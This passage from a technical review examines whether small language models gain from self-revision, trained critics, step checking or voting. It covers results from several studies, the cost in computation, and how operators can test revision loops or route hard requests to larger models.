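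Their argument assumes that an answer counts only if all of its L parts are right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, and the parts are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a booking that takes ten steps, as p rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the share of complete bookings rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. Counting only complete bookings makes the weakest model look incapable and the strongest look competent, whereas partial credit would show that skill at each step improves gradually.

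Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by how many changes they needed to match the right answer, the jumps disappeared. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

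Several of the results on agents and revision use all-or-nothing scoring, which exaggerates how suddenly an ability appears. With ARTIS, Qwen3-4B lost 1.5 points on BFCL's all-or-nothing score and gained 24 on ACEBench's partial-credit score, though the tasks also differ, so scoring may not fully explain the gap. REFINEBENCH's pass-or-fail scoring can also hide a small model's partial improvements. All-or-nothing scoring still measures usefulness well, and an operator may prefer it because a customer has little use for a booking that is 90% right.

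Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out real jumps, and later work offers evidence for some. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

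Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and its counterpart with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the right option, and found the same turning point. One of these measures, the Brier score, had also been improving before that point, though they argue that such improvement does not always reflect progress on the task. Their threshold is a level of loss rather than a fixed parameter count, so a small model can reach it with enough training. A model that reaches it starts to improve but does not suddenly become competent.

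*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise rejects the claim that emergent abilities vanish under other measures, and considers the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used in one analysis very strict. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds abrupt changes in continuous measures of a model's vocabulary and word length. However, these changes occur during training rather than between models of different sizes, and they concern the text a model writes, not its ability to criticise itself.

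The net gain from revision can have a threshold without a jump in any ability. Suppose three models each get 60% of first answers right, with repair rates of 10%, 15% and 20% and damage rates of 10%, 8% and 6%. Both rates improve in even steps, and the net gain goes from −2.0 points to +1.2 and then +4.4. Revision hurts the first model and helps the second, even though the second has no new ability.

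The measurements so far don't show whether the change with model size is gradual or sudden. On GSM8K, self-selection trailed vote counting by 8.0, 5.3 and 2.0 points as Mirzaei's models grew, which looks gradual. On MATH-500 the deficits were 11.3, 17.3 and 1.3 points, which looks sudden, but each figure comes from only 150 questions and there are only three sizes. A better experiment would use more sizes from one family and record the probability each model assigns to the right answer before and after the critique. This would detect critiques that raise a small model's probability of the right answer, but not enough to change its reply.

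## Whether training or prompting can supply the missing ability

If a model gains nothing from revising its answers but does gain after further training or with a different prompt, its size was not the limit. A gain from a new prompt is more direct evidence that the model already had the skill, because prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and can only bring out what the model has learned. Training could bring out an existing skill or add a new one.

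Training often improves a model's first answers too, so a higher score after training doesn't show that revision has become useful. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter booking model practises on thousands of solved bookings and its first-answer score rises from 40% to 50%. Revision may still add nothing to that score. Training has made revision worthwhile only if the revised answers beat the trained model's own first answers. They should also beat what the model would score by using the same number of tokens for voting.

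### How good a check has to be

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proved how accurate a model's checks must be for checking to help. In the paper's set-up, a model solves a problem in steps and judges each step as soon as it has written it. If it judges the step correct, it moves on. Otherwise it discards the step and retries it.

Let q be the chance that a proposed step is right, v the share of right steps that the model accepts, and w the share of wrong steps that it accepts. Without checking, the model gets every step right with probability q^n. With checking, the probability is

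(q·v / (q·v + (1 − q)·w))^n,

which is higher whenever v is greater than w. The model only has to accept right steps more often than wrong ones, which is also what the accept-or-reject check in Song and colleagues' analysis requires. Take a ten-step booking in which the model gets 80% of steps right, and let it accept 70% of right steps and 20% of wrong ones. Checking raises the share of correct bookings from 11% to 50%, and a successful run proposes about 17 steps instead of ten.

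The proof assumes that the model can try each step any number of times and cannot recover once it accepts a wrong one. It also assumes that q, v and w stay the same after any number of rejections. That is doubtful, because a model that has rejected several of its own attempts probably doesn't understand the problem.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues drop the last assumption. Suppose the chance of proposing and accepting a right step falls with each attempt, but never to less than k times its previous value. Checking is then certain to help if

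(1 − v) / (k·(1 − q)) + w < 1,

with q and v taken from the first attempt and w from the worst one. In the booking example with k = 0.8, the model would have to accept at least 87% of right steps, not just more than 20%. Checking might still help below that level, but the proof no longer promises it.

### Transformers with a few million parameters

Yu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) also trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The largest is about one-sixtieth the size of a 1-billion-parameter model. Each network learned either multiplication or Sudoku from worked examples, then learned to judge its own steps from labels generated by a rule-based program. Some networks labelled each step as a whole right or wrong, while others labelled every digit or calculation within it.

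The table shows the percentage of harder problems solved without and with checking. These problems are of the kind used in training and consist of multiplications of six- to eight-digit numbers and Sudoku grids with 36 to 53 blanks.

| Parameters | Multiplication, single label | Multiplication, detailed labels | Sudoku, single label | Sudoku, detailed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 52.7 / 44.6 | 2.2 / 4.8 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
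| 4 million | 56.9 / 62.2 | 43.4 / 47.6 | 40.9 / 46.3 | 5.2 / 16.9 |
| 16 million | 65.2 / 76.7 | 65.9 / 76.4 | 50.1 / 53.1 | 46.9 / 57.9 |

Checking raised the scores of the two larger networks by 3 to 12 points in all eight comparisons. The 1-million-parameter network lost 8 points on multiplication with single labels but gained slightly with detailed ones, so the effect of checking depended on the kind of check as well as on network size.

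That loss of 8 points also shows that the simple condition is too weak in practice. The network accepted 3.8% of wrong steps and 62.4% of right ones, which easily satisfies v > w. But it had a limited number of attempts, and in multiplication it chose its first attempt at each step deterministically and sampled later ones. So when it rejected a right step, it replaced its best guess with a riskier one.

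With detailed labels, letting the 4-million-parameter network go back several steps raised its Sudoku score from 5.2% to 45.7%. In multiplication, the same option lowered its score from 43.4% to 42.4%. Mistakes are easier to spot in Sudoku, where a wrong number soon produces a visible clash in the grid, than in multiplication, where a wrong running total looks like any other number.

Training a network to judge steps sometimes helped more than using its judgements did. After learning to judge steps, the 1-million-parameter network solved 52.7% of the hard multiplications without using its judgements, up from 2.0% before. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, mostly made the multiplication networks reject fewer right steps but accept more wrong ones.

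These results refute the idea that a network needs billions of parameters before it can usefully check its own work. They are much weaker evidence about general language models. Each network had a single task, a vocabulary of 128 tokens and a program that could label every step correctly. No such program exists for most requests to a travel agent. The skill was also narrow. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, slightly longer than those in training, the 16-million-parameter network with single labels rejected 86% of its correct steps and solved about 1% of the problems. Yu and colleagues write that researchers still need to examine whether their findings apply to language models.

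### Training a model to revise its own answers

In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) taught Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to end each solution with a marker meaning either "stop" or "revise". The models first learned to prefer "stop" after their right solutions and "revise" after their wrong ones. They then learned to follow "revise" with a correct solution. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 28.1% on GSM8K after this two-stage training, compared with 22.6% when it learned both skills at once from the same data.

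The comparison models started from the same point and trained on correct solutions, including their own, but did not practise revising. The table gives the best score any of them achieved.

| Model and question set | Others: one answer | Others: vote of three | Others: vote of five | ReVISE: one answer | ReVISE: vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, GSM8K | 26.2 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 28.1 | 32.8 |
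| 1 billion, MATH-500 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| 8 billion, MATH-500 | 30.8 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 33.6 | 37.6 |

ReVISE did best in every comparison where the methods gave the same number of answers, but one ReVISE answer can contain two full solutions. A fairer test compares one ReVISE answer with a vote over three answers. ReVISE leads by 1.0, 0.3 and 0.4 points, all well within what chance could produce. It therefore roughly matches a small vote while writing at most two solutions instead of three, which is better than most untrained revision does.

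Weighting votes by the trained model's confidence in its own answers barely improved on an ordinary vote. Lee, Oh and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of the "stop" marker. With eight answers from the 1-billion-parameter model, this scored 33.9% on GSM8K, compared with 33.2% for an unweighted count. The trained model could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 76%. But frequent answers are also more likely to be right, so the count already contains much of the same information.

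Another experiment tested whether the model was revising its first solution or just starting again. The model did worse when it discarded the first solution and wrote a new one than when it revised the first. However, it wrote the new solutions with some randomness and the revisions without any, which may explain part of the difference.

ReVISE also improved an instruction-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter model. The model's GSM8K score rose from 48.6% to 52.3% with ReVISE training, but fell to 44.0% or less with training on correct solutions alone.

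### Training a separate critic

In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model solves problems, a second model of the same size criticises its solutions, and the first model revises them. The researchers trained the solver first and then froze it, so any later improvement had to come from the critic.

The first version of the method rewarded the critic based only on the revised answers, and this didn't work well. Depending on the exact reward, the critic became either too cautious, protecting right answers but fixing few wrong ones, or too aggressive, fixing more but also making more right answers wrong. The final method has two stages. The first rewards the critic for correctly judging whether an answer is right. The second rewards it for revisions that succeed, with a smaller reward to preserve its judgement.

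| Solver and critic | Question set | No critic | Critic trained on examples | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 36.9 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 66.0 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AQuA (algebra) | 50.0 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AQuA (algebra) | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | GSM8K | 49.3 | 50.8 | 53.0 |

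On AQuA, critics trained only on examples made the Qwen models worse, but the same models improved once their critics were trained with reinforcement learning. A study that stopped after the first kind of training could have reported a minimum size above 7 billion parameters. The Llama model gained 3.7 points on AQuA, much less than the Qwen models, which suggests that the model family affects how well the training works.

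Xi and colleagues compared the method with majority voting on MATH and GSM8K, and reported that it used computation more efficiently than sampling three times as many separate answers. In one comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, the voting model had its own reinforcement training and scored 49.8% with a single answer. Majority voting raised this to 52.4% with three answers and 56.8% with twelve. One round of answer, critique and revision, which takes three calls, scored 58.4%. When an untrained Qwen2.5 model of this size chose among its own answers in Mirzaei's tests, it only matched majority voting, so a lead of 6 points with the same number of calls is substantial.

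This is the strongest evidence from these training studies that a small model's revision can beat voting. However, the comparison counts calls rather than tokens, and a critique that goes through every step may be long. The method also requires running two 7-billion-parameter models, although a second model may not be essential. SCoRe, an earlier method that trains one model to correct itself, reached 56.5% in the same tests, also above the score for three votes.

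The trained 7-billion-parameter critic could also judge a much larger model, correctly assessing 89% of Qwen2.5-72B's answers to MATH-500. The larger model's score rose by only 1.2 points because it had fewer errors left and some of those were presumably too hard for it to fix.

### Stating a judgement

A model may be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones without being able to say which are which. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* tests the first ability, perception, by checking whether the model's internal probabilities differ between correct and incorrect reasoning. It tests the second, verbalization, by asking the model whether the reasoning is right and checking its "yes" or "no" answer.

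All the models tested, from five families, passed the perception tests. Every Qwen model also gave useful verdicts, but the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 gave almost none. After five minutes of training on 1,000 examples of yes-or-no verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B rose from zero to 2.67 on a scale where zero means that the verdicts do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such brief training can hardly have taught the model mathematics, so it more likely taught it to express a distinction it could already make.

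The paper does not report any improvement in the model's answers, so there is no gain to compare with voting. The result also comes from a base model, and instruction tuning strengthened the verdicts more than fivefold in a 7-billion-parameter model. This problem therefore may not explain why the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B failed to benefit from ARTIS. The result does show that a small model's poor verdicts are weak evidence that it cannot recognise errors.

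### Errors that models correct only for other people

*Self-Correction Bench* tests for an unused ability to correct errors by changing who appears to have made them. Researcher Ken Tsui placed the same wrong text either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. If the model corrects the error only when it seems to be the user's, it has the necessary knowledge but does not apply it to its own text.

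Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when it is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when it has to recover from its own errors instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's errors and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models that had not been trained to reason at length. Models of similar size differed widely. On very easy questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 83%, compared with 18% for Qwen2.5-7B.

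Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. A one-word prompt cannot teach a model arithmetic, so it must be activating something the model has already learned. Tsui suggests that the models rarely correct themselves because they have seen few examples of self-correction. In several widely used instruction-tuning datasets, the typical answer contains no words like "Wait", while typical answers written by reasoning models contain between 30 and 170.

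Training on such examples had a similar effect. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. On school mathematics problems with errors inserted in its own reply, the model then recovered from 36% of the errors. Before training, its blind spot was 97%, so it could have recovered from at most 3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

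However, the size of the blind spot depends on the use of artificial errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, which they could therefore have caught the first time. They may be unable to correct the rest whether the text is presented as their own or someone else's, so the models have been shown to have only a small unused ability to correct their natural mistakes.

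Every test question also contained an error, so "Wait" had no right answers to spoil, and the results do not show its damage rate.

### Small models recover less often from inserted errors

A similar experiment looks much less encouraging for small models. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and each original model continued its solution as if it had written the mistake itself. In a second version, all seven models continued the same solutions, which a different model had started. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

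| Model | GSM8K, no inserted error | GSM8K, error in own solution | GSM8K, error in shared solution | MATH-500, no inserted error | MATH-500, error in own solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
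| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

On GSM8K, an error in their own solutions lowered the scores of the three models under 30 billion parameters by an average of 78 points, and those of the three models with 32 to 72 billion by an average of 45. The paper's text gives 41.7 for the larger models, which does not match its scores. The small models could solve nearly nine in ten of these problems on their own, so they did not lack the mathematical ability.

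The apparent threshold near 30 billion parameters may not be due to size alone. The models come from several families, and Silver and colleagues warn that their study did not compare sizes within a family. Training appears to matter at least as much as size. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, recovered from errors in its own solutions more often than the two models with more than twice as many parameters.

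QwQ's recovery also depended on the style of the text. When it continued solutions that another model had started, its score fell from 66.4% to 24.0%, because it often failed to begin its usual self-questioning. It had the ability but often did not use it after an unfamiliar opening. The three smallest models might also have an ability that they did not use. Silver and colleagues never showed them the same errors as a user's work or added a word such as "Wait", so the results cannot show whether these models lack the ability or only failed to use it.

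### Reflection during pre-training

Testing one model repeatedly as it trains avoids some of the problems of comparing different model families. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI tested 40 versions of the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter OLMo-2 models, saved during pre-training, before any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It gave the models faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," and checked whether they reached the right answer. Some of the reasoning came from stronger models, and the rest came from the tested models' own mistakes.

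The researchers measured how often the models reached the right answer and how often they explicitly acknowledged an error, whether or not they then fixed it. Another language model counted the acknowledgements. When the researchers checked its work, at least 95% of the acknowledgements it counted were real, but it had missed between a quarter and two-fifths of all the real ones.

A 7-billion-parameter version trained on 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its eventual training, already acknowledged errors with remarks such as "Wait, we forgot the cow!" The ability to correct other models' errors improved steadily with training. Across the six question sets, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pre-training computation was between 0.70 and 0.84.

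The models had much more trouble with their own errors. The correlation between accuracy and computation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69, and the correlation for acknowledging errors was higher on every set, from 0.49 to 0.88. The paper reports that models showed some ability to correct themselves in 64.2% of cases. Each case is a whole question set attempted by one version of a model, and a single corrected answer is enough to count, so the figure is not the share of errors that models fixed. The test was deliberately hard, since it kept only questions that every version of a given size had answered wrongly.

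On one set, which asks for the input that makes a program produce a given output, the models began to acknowledge their errors well before they could correct them. The researchers suggest that reflection naturally develops before correction. The evidence for this order comes from a single task, but if it holds more widely, a model could go through a stage when it doubts its answers but cannot improve them, and revision would be most likely to do harm then.

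Training also determined how much a prompt could achieve. The prompt "Wait," helped mainly when the model then explicitly acknowledged an error, which versions with more training did more often. It cannot get a model to acknowledge errors if the model has barely begun to learn to do so.

These measurements combine model size with the amount of training. The paper estimates computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens counts the same as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 875 billion. Longer training can therefore make up for fewer parameters, at least by this measure.

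The researchers also hypothesize that there must be a "critical threshold" of self-reflection in pre-training, above which later training is likely to produce a good reasoning model. They did not give the saved versions any later training, so they could not observe which ones became good reasoners, and they report correlations that show a gradual rise. Testing the hypothesis would require giving many versions the same further training and seeing whether the results jump at some level of self-reflection.

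### Whether training only moves the minimum

One could still argue that a minimum exists, and that a model that starts to benefit after training has reached it. The theorem supports a version of this argument. If a model accepts wrong steps as often as right ones, checking cannot help it, however large it is. This is a true minimum, but it is very low and applies to the skill of checking.

The model must also have some ability at the task itself. To learn when to revise, a ReVISE model needs examples of its own right and wrong solutions, so the method cannot start from problems the model never solves. The verdict study's first test used 51 competition problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B never solved. The researchers conclude that better verdicts would not let such a model teach itself, because it writes no correct solutions to learn from. The 1-million-parameter network had the same problem with hard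 Sudoku grids.

Testing the reply requires measuring the skill separately, which Xi and colleagues do for the critic's judgement. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, reinforcement training raised the share of correct judgements from 66.5% to 82.8%, and the gain from revision grew from 7.3 to 11.7 points. Revision already helped at the lower accuracy, so the relation looks gradual. For Llama3.2-3B, a critic trained by another method judged slightly less accurately than one trained on examples (63.9% against 68.1%) but produced a slightly larger gain, so accuracy of judgement is unlikely to be the only skill that matters.

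Size could still limit how much of the skill a model can learn from training. Critique-RL shows no clear trend between 3 and 7 billion parameters, since the larger model gained more on two question sets and less on the third. On MATH-500, ReVISE beat other training methods by 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.8 points at 8 billion, but the difference between those leads could be chance. Neither study trained a language model with fewer than 1 billion parameters, so general models could still have a minimum size below that.

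## Choosing how to spend inference on a weak model

An operator who wants better results than a weak model gives can pay for more inference or switch to a larger model. A loop that raises accuracy is not worth paying for if a somewhat larger model does as well in one attempt for less money. ARTIS allows a direct comparison because Zeng and colleagues counted the calls and tokens that Qwen3-8B needed on the 200 BFCL base tasks.

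### What the ARTIS gain costs

Qwen3-8B solved 21.0% of the tasks in 2,497 calls when it acted directly. It wrote about 80,000 tokens and read 15.2 million, because every call repeats the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. With five rehearsals it solved 29.5%, but the system made 25,809 calls, wrote 2.69 million tokens and read 200 million, or about a million per task. These totals include the simulator's calls.

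Qwen3-14B solved 29.0% of the tasks acting directly, one task fewer. The table gives the estimated computation for each route. The estimates assume that computation per token read or written is proportional to the number of parameters, and that the larger models read and write as many tokens as Qwen3-8B did when acting directly.

| Route | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) | Computation (8B direct = 1) |
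|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 21.0% | 15.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARTIS, one rehearsal | 25.0% | 55.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARTIS, five rehearsals | 29.5% | 202.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, sequential revision, five proposals per step | 25.5% | 326.1 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 29.0% | 15.2 (assumed) | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 30.5% | 15.2 (assumed) | 4 |

On these assumptions, ARTIS with five rehearsals uses 7.6 times as much computation as Qwen3-14B for the same result. Even with one rehearsal, it uses twice as much and solves eight fewer tasks. The assumption about output length has little effect, because output tokens are only 0.5% of the total in direct execution. The number of calls matters more, but Qwen3-14B would have to make more than seven times as many calls as Qwen3-8B to lose its advantage. If rereading text took no computation, the ratio would rise from 7.6 to 19.

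The assumption about parameters probably favours the small model. For each new token, a model also reads a stored record of the earlier text, and this record doesn't shrink in proportion to the model. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that doubling the size of a Qwen3 model enlarges the record by only 18%. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB for the record and 1.2 GB for its weights.

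With these costs included, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that extra computation on competition mathematics was best spent on a larger Qwen3 model up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then on longer reasoning or more attempts. For Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the switch came at 7 billion. These thresholds show what is most cost-effective on data-centre hardware, and models below them can still gain from extra attempts.

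### When the small model is still the better choice

A larger model may not fit in memory, and sampling several outputs from a smaller one can sometimes match its quality. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), choosing among eight translations from a 14-billion-parameter model matched a single translation from a 72-billion-parameter model, with at least 28 GB of memory instead of 114 GB. When memory was plentiful, larger models generally gave better quality for the same computation.

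Limited memory is a weaker reason to use ARTIS, because its simulator is a second 8-billion-parameter model, and the two models together have more parameters than Qwen3-14B. Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B as the simulator by adding a small set of weights without changing the original ones. One copy of the model could then serve both roles, but in that test the agent solved 27.0% of the tasks, fewer than Qwen3-14B solved without help.

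On a phone, parallel attempts can add very little time. Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, note that the matrix unit in a common phone chip works on blocks of 32 rows, while a model writing one answer fills a single row. Parallel attempts can use the idle rows, but sequential attempts can't because each has to wait for the one before it. The model also has to be compressed carefully to run on the phone. Llama-3.2-1B solved 15.9% of MATH-500 problems under one compression method and 2.1% under the chip maker's own.

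Privacy or offline use can rule out a remote model regardless of cost. A travel agent that must keep passport details on its own machines, or a guide whose tablet has no signal, can use only a model that runs on local hardware. Spare capacity also affects whether extra inference is worthwhile. *ATEST* (2026) found that the cost of one extra attempt on a shared graphics processor varied by a factor of up to 4.1 with the load, so a loop that is too expensive when the processor is busy may be practical when demand is low.

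### A test to run before adding a loop

An operator can find out whether a loop helps by running it on tasks with known answers. For the booking model, these could be past requests for which staff have identified the right flight. The operator should record the first answer, the final answer, whether a program could read each one, whether the loop triggered, and how many tokens the model read and wrote. Suppose the results for 620 requests are as follows.

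| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| First answer right | 248 |
| Wrong at first, right after the loop | 78 |
| Right at first, wrong after the loop | 47 |
| Final answer right | 279 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But suppose the program could not read the first answer in 40 of the 78 requests the loop repaired, and could read both answers in all 47 it spoiled. Among requests with two readable answers, the loop then repaired 38 and spoiled 47. The operator should first raise the token limit or add a short request for the final answer, and then test again.

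If the loop is optional, the trigger rate shows how much of the final score the loop can have influenced. The last comparison is with voting that uses the same number of tokens, so if the loop uses six times as many tokens as one attempt, voting should get six attempts. For tasks whose answers a program cannot count, a larger model with the same inference budget is a suitable comparison.

The number of tasks needed depends on how many results change. Requests that are right both times or wrong both times carry no information about which version is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. Count each repair as +1, each damaged answer as −1 and everything else as 0. If c is the share of tasks that changed in either direction and g is the net gain, the variance of these scores is c − g². The standard formula, which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics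 for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applies to language models, then gives the required number of tasks:

n = 7.85 · (c − g²) / g².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. For a gain of 5 points:

| Results that change | Repaired / damaged per 100 tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.5 / 0.5 | about 180 |
| 10% | 7.5 / 2.5 | about 310 |
| 20% | 12.5 / 7.5 | about 620 |
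| 33% | 19 / 14 | about 1,030 |

The last row closely matches Kotawala's example, in which 1,028 shared tasks are enough for two systems that score 65% and 60%. If each system answered a different set of tasks, each would need 1,471. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended comparing models question by question for this reason.

An operator doesn't know c in advance but can estimate it roughly from a pilot of 100 tasks. Comparing the loop with voting will often take more tasks than comparing it with its own first answers, because two separate procedures tend to disagree more often. Similar tasks also provide less evidence, so 620 requests built from 20 templates are less informative than 620 unrelated ones. When Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related, the number of neighbouring pairs in a leaderboard's top ten that the data could not reliably separate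 rose from four of nine to six.

### How gains vary by task

Results on one kind of task are a poor guide to results on another. Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025) tested seven Amazon Nova and Anthropic Claude models with up to three rounds of reflection in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, a study by Amazon Web Services and the retailer Zalando. The models are commercial and their sizes are undisclosed, but Nova Micro is one of the cheapest.

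On 100 mathematics problems, one round raised Nova Micro's score from 22% to 71% and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 74% to 86%. Nova Micro also rose from 85% to 95% at classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. In translation, one round made three of the four Nova models worse, while the Claude models generally improved. Most models had mixed or negative results when writing SQL database queries. On that task, Nova Micro's score did not change after one round, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell by about 5%.

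The prompts probably explain much of this pattern. In mathematics, the first prompt asked only for the answer, while the reflection prompt told the model to restate its answer by "thinking step by step", so the models may have reasoned properly for the first time during reflection. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one in mathematics, which is unusual for revision and fits this explanation. The first SQL prompt already asked for reasoning, and there the benefit mostly disappeared. (The paper also gives Nova Micro's starting score in mathematics as 30% in one place, with 64% after reflection, so the size of the gain is uncertain.) An operator should therefore try a better first prompt before paying for a second call.

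External feedback helped Nova Micro with SQL. After one round, it scored 70.7% without feedback, 73.2% with the result of running its query, and 77.3% with comments on its answer from the larger Nova Pro. Running a query reveals an error message or an empty table, but not whether the query answers the question. Across all seven models, feedback improved the result in only 61% of cases.

Reflection can be good value when the small model is cheap enough. On movie reviews, Nova Micro with one round of reflection came within a point of Claude Sonnet 3.7 without reflection, at an eighteenth of the cost. On SQL, Nova Lite reached 74% in about 3 seconds with one round, while Sonnet 3.7 took more than 35 seconds to reach 71% with three. Storing the earlier conversation so the provider doesn't have to process it again cut the cost of three rounds by up to 28%, but hardly reduced the delay.

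Butler and colleagues also tested reflection on 102 pieces of Zalando's marketing text, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated and adapted. The same model judged the results. With reflection, the share of German versions it rated at least as good as a copywriter's rose from 38% to 47%. The French and Spanish shares each rose by one percentage point, and the French texts moved further from the copywriters' wording. The German gain may be partly due to the model giving higher ratings to text in its own style.

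### Matching the method to the task

Voting is the natural first choice when a program can count the answers, since no untrained revision method reliably beat it with the same number of tokens in Mirzaei's experiments. For code, running tests is better than having the model judge its own program, provided the operator limits the number of attempts. For factual questions, retrieval is the better choice, since it helped small models more than self-critique did in Advani's study.

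Plans and summaries have no matching final answers to count, and often no test to run. A small critic can be enough for these tasks if a larger model does the revising, since Yang, Harris and colleagues found that the critic's size mattered least. But the operator then pays for the larger model on every request, so the obvious comparison is with letting that model do the whole job, which may be simpler and better.

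For agents, the length of the task is a useful guide. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 16 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 30 tool-use tasks at six levels of difficulty. The smallest model with a success rate reliably above 80% on a single tool call had 3 billion parameters. For two calls in a row, the smallest model reliably above 70% had 2 billion parameters, and no model was reliably above 80%. When the agent had to choose its next step from an earlier result, no open model was reliably above 60%.

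GPT-5 also failed to solve this problem, scoring 51% on the branching tasks and 10% on long plans, though it dates from 2025 and newer models may do much better. Each level has only five tasks, so the boundaries are rough, but they still suggest that an operator should break a long job into single calls where possible before adding a loop.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also compare the cost per successful task. A 3-billion-parameter Granite model cost $0.00046 per success, about a seventieth of GPT-5's $0.0327, but it failed 60% of the tasks. This measure leaves out the damage a failure causes, which is trivial when the agent can repeat a search but substantial when it buys the wrong plane ticket.

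### Passing hard cases to a larger model

An operator can send only the hard cases to a larger model instead of trying to improve every answer from the small one. A router selects a model before the small model answers, while a cascade lets the small model answer first and then determines whether to keep the result. *SATER* (2025) describes cascades as more stable and generally more accurate, but they require the small model to generate a complete answer first.

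If a request costs 1 unit on the small model and k units on the large one, a cascade that tries the small model first and passes a share e of requests to the large one costs 1 + e·k per request on average. Using the large model every time costs k, so the cascade saves money only when e is below 1 − 1/k. With models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, k is about 1.75, so the cascade must pass on less than about 43% of requests to save money. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion, the limit is about 79%.

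Reported savings vary widely. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that the router RouteLLM cut costs by a factor of 3.7 on open-ended conversation, but only 1.5 on school mathematics and 1.4 on exam questions. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that one system cut costs by 60% with a 1.6% loss of quality. With another system, sending 40% of requests to the smaller model lowered quality by about 4% when the gap between the two models was moderate, and by up to 10.3% when it was large.

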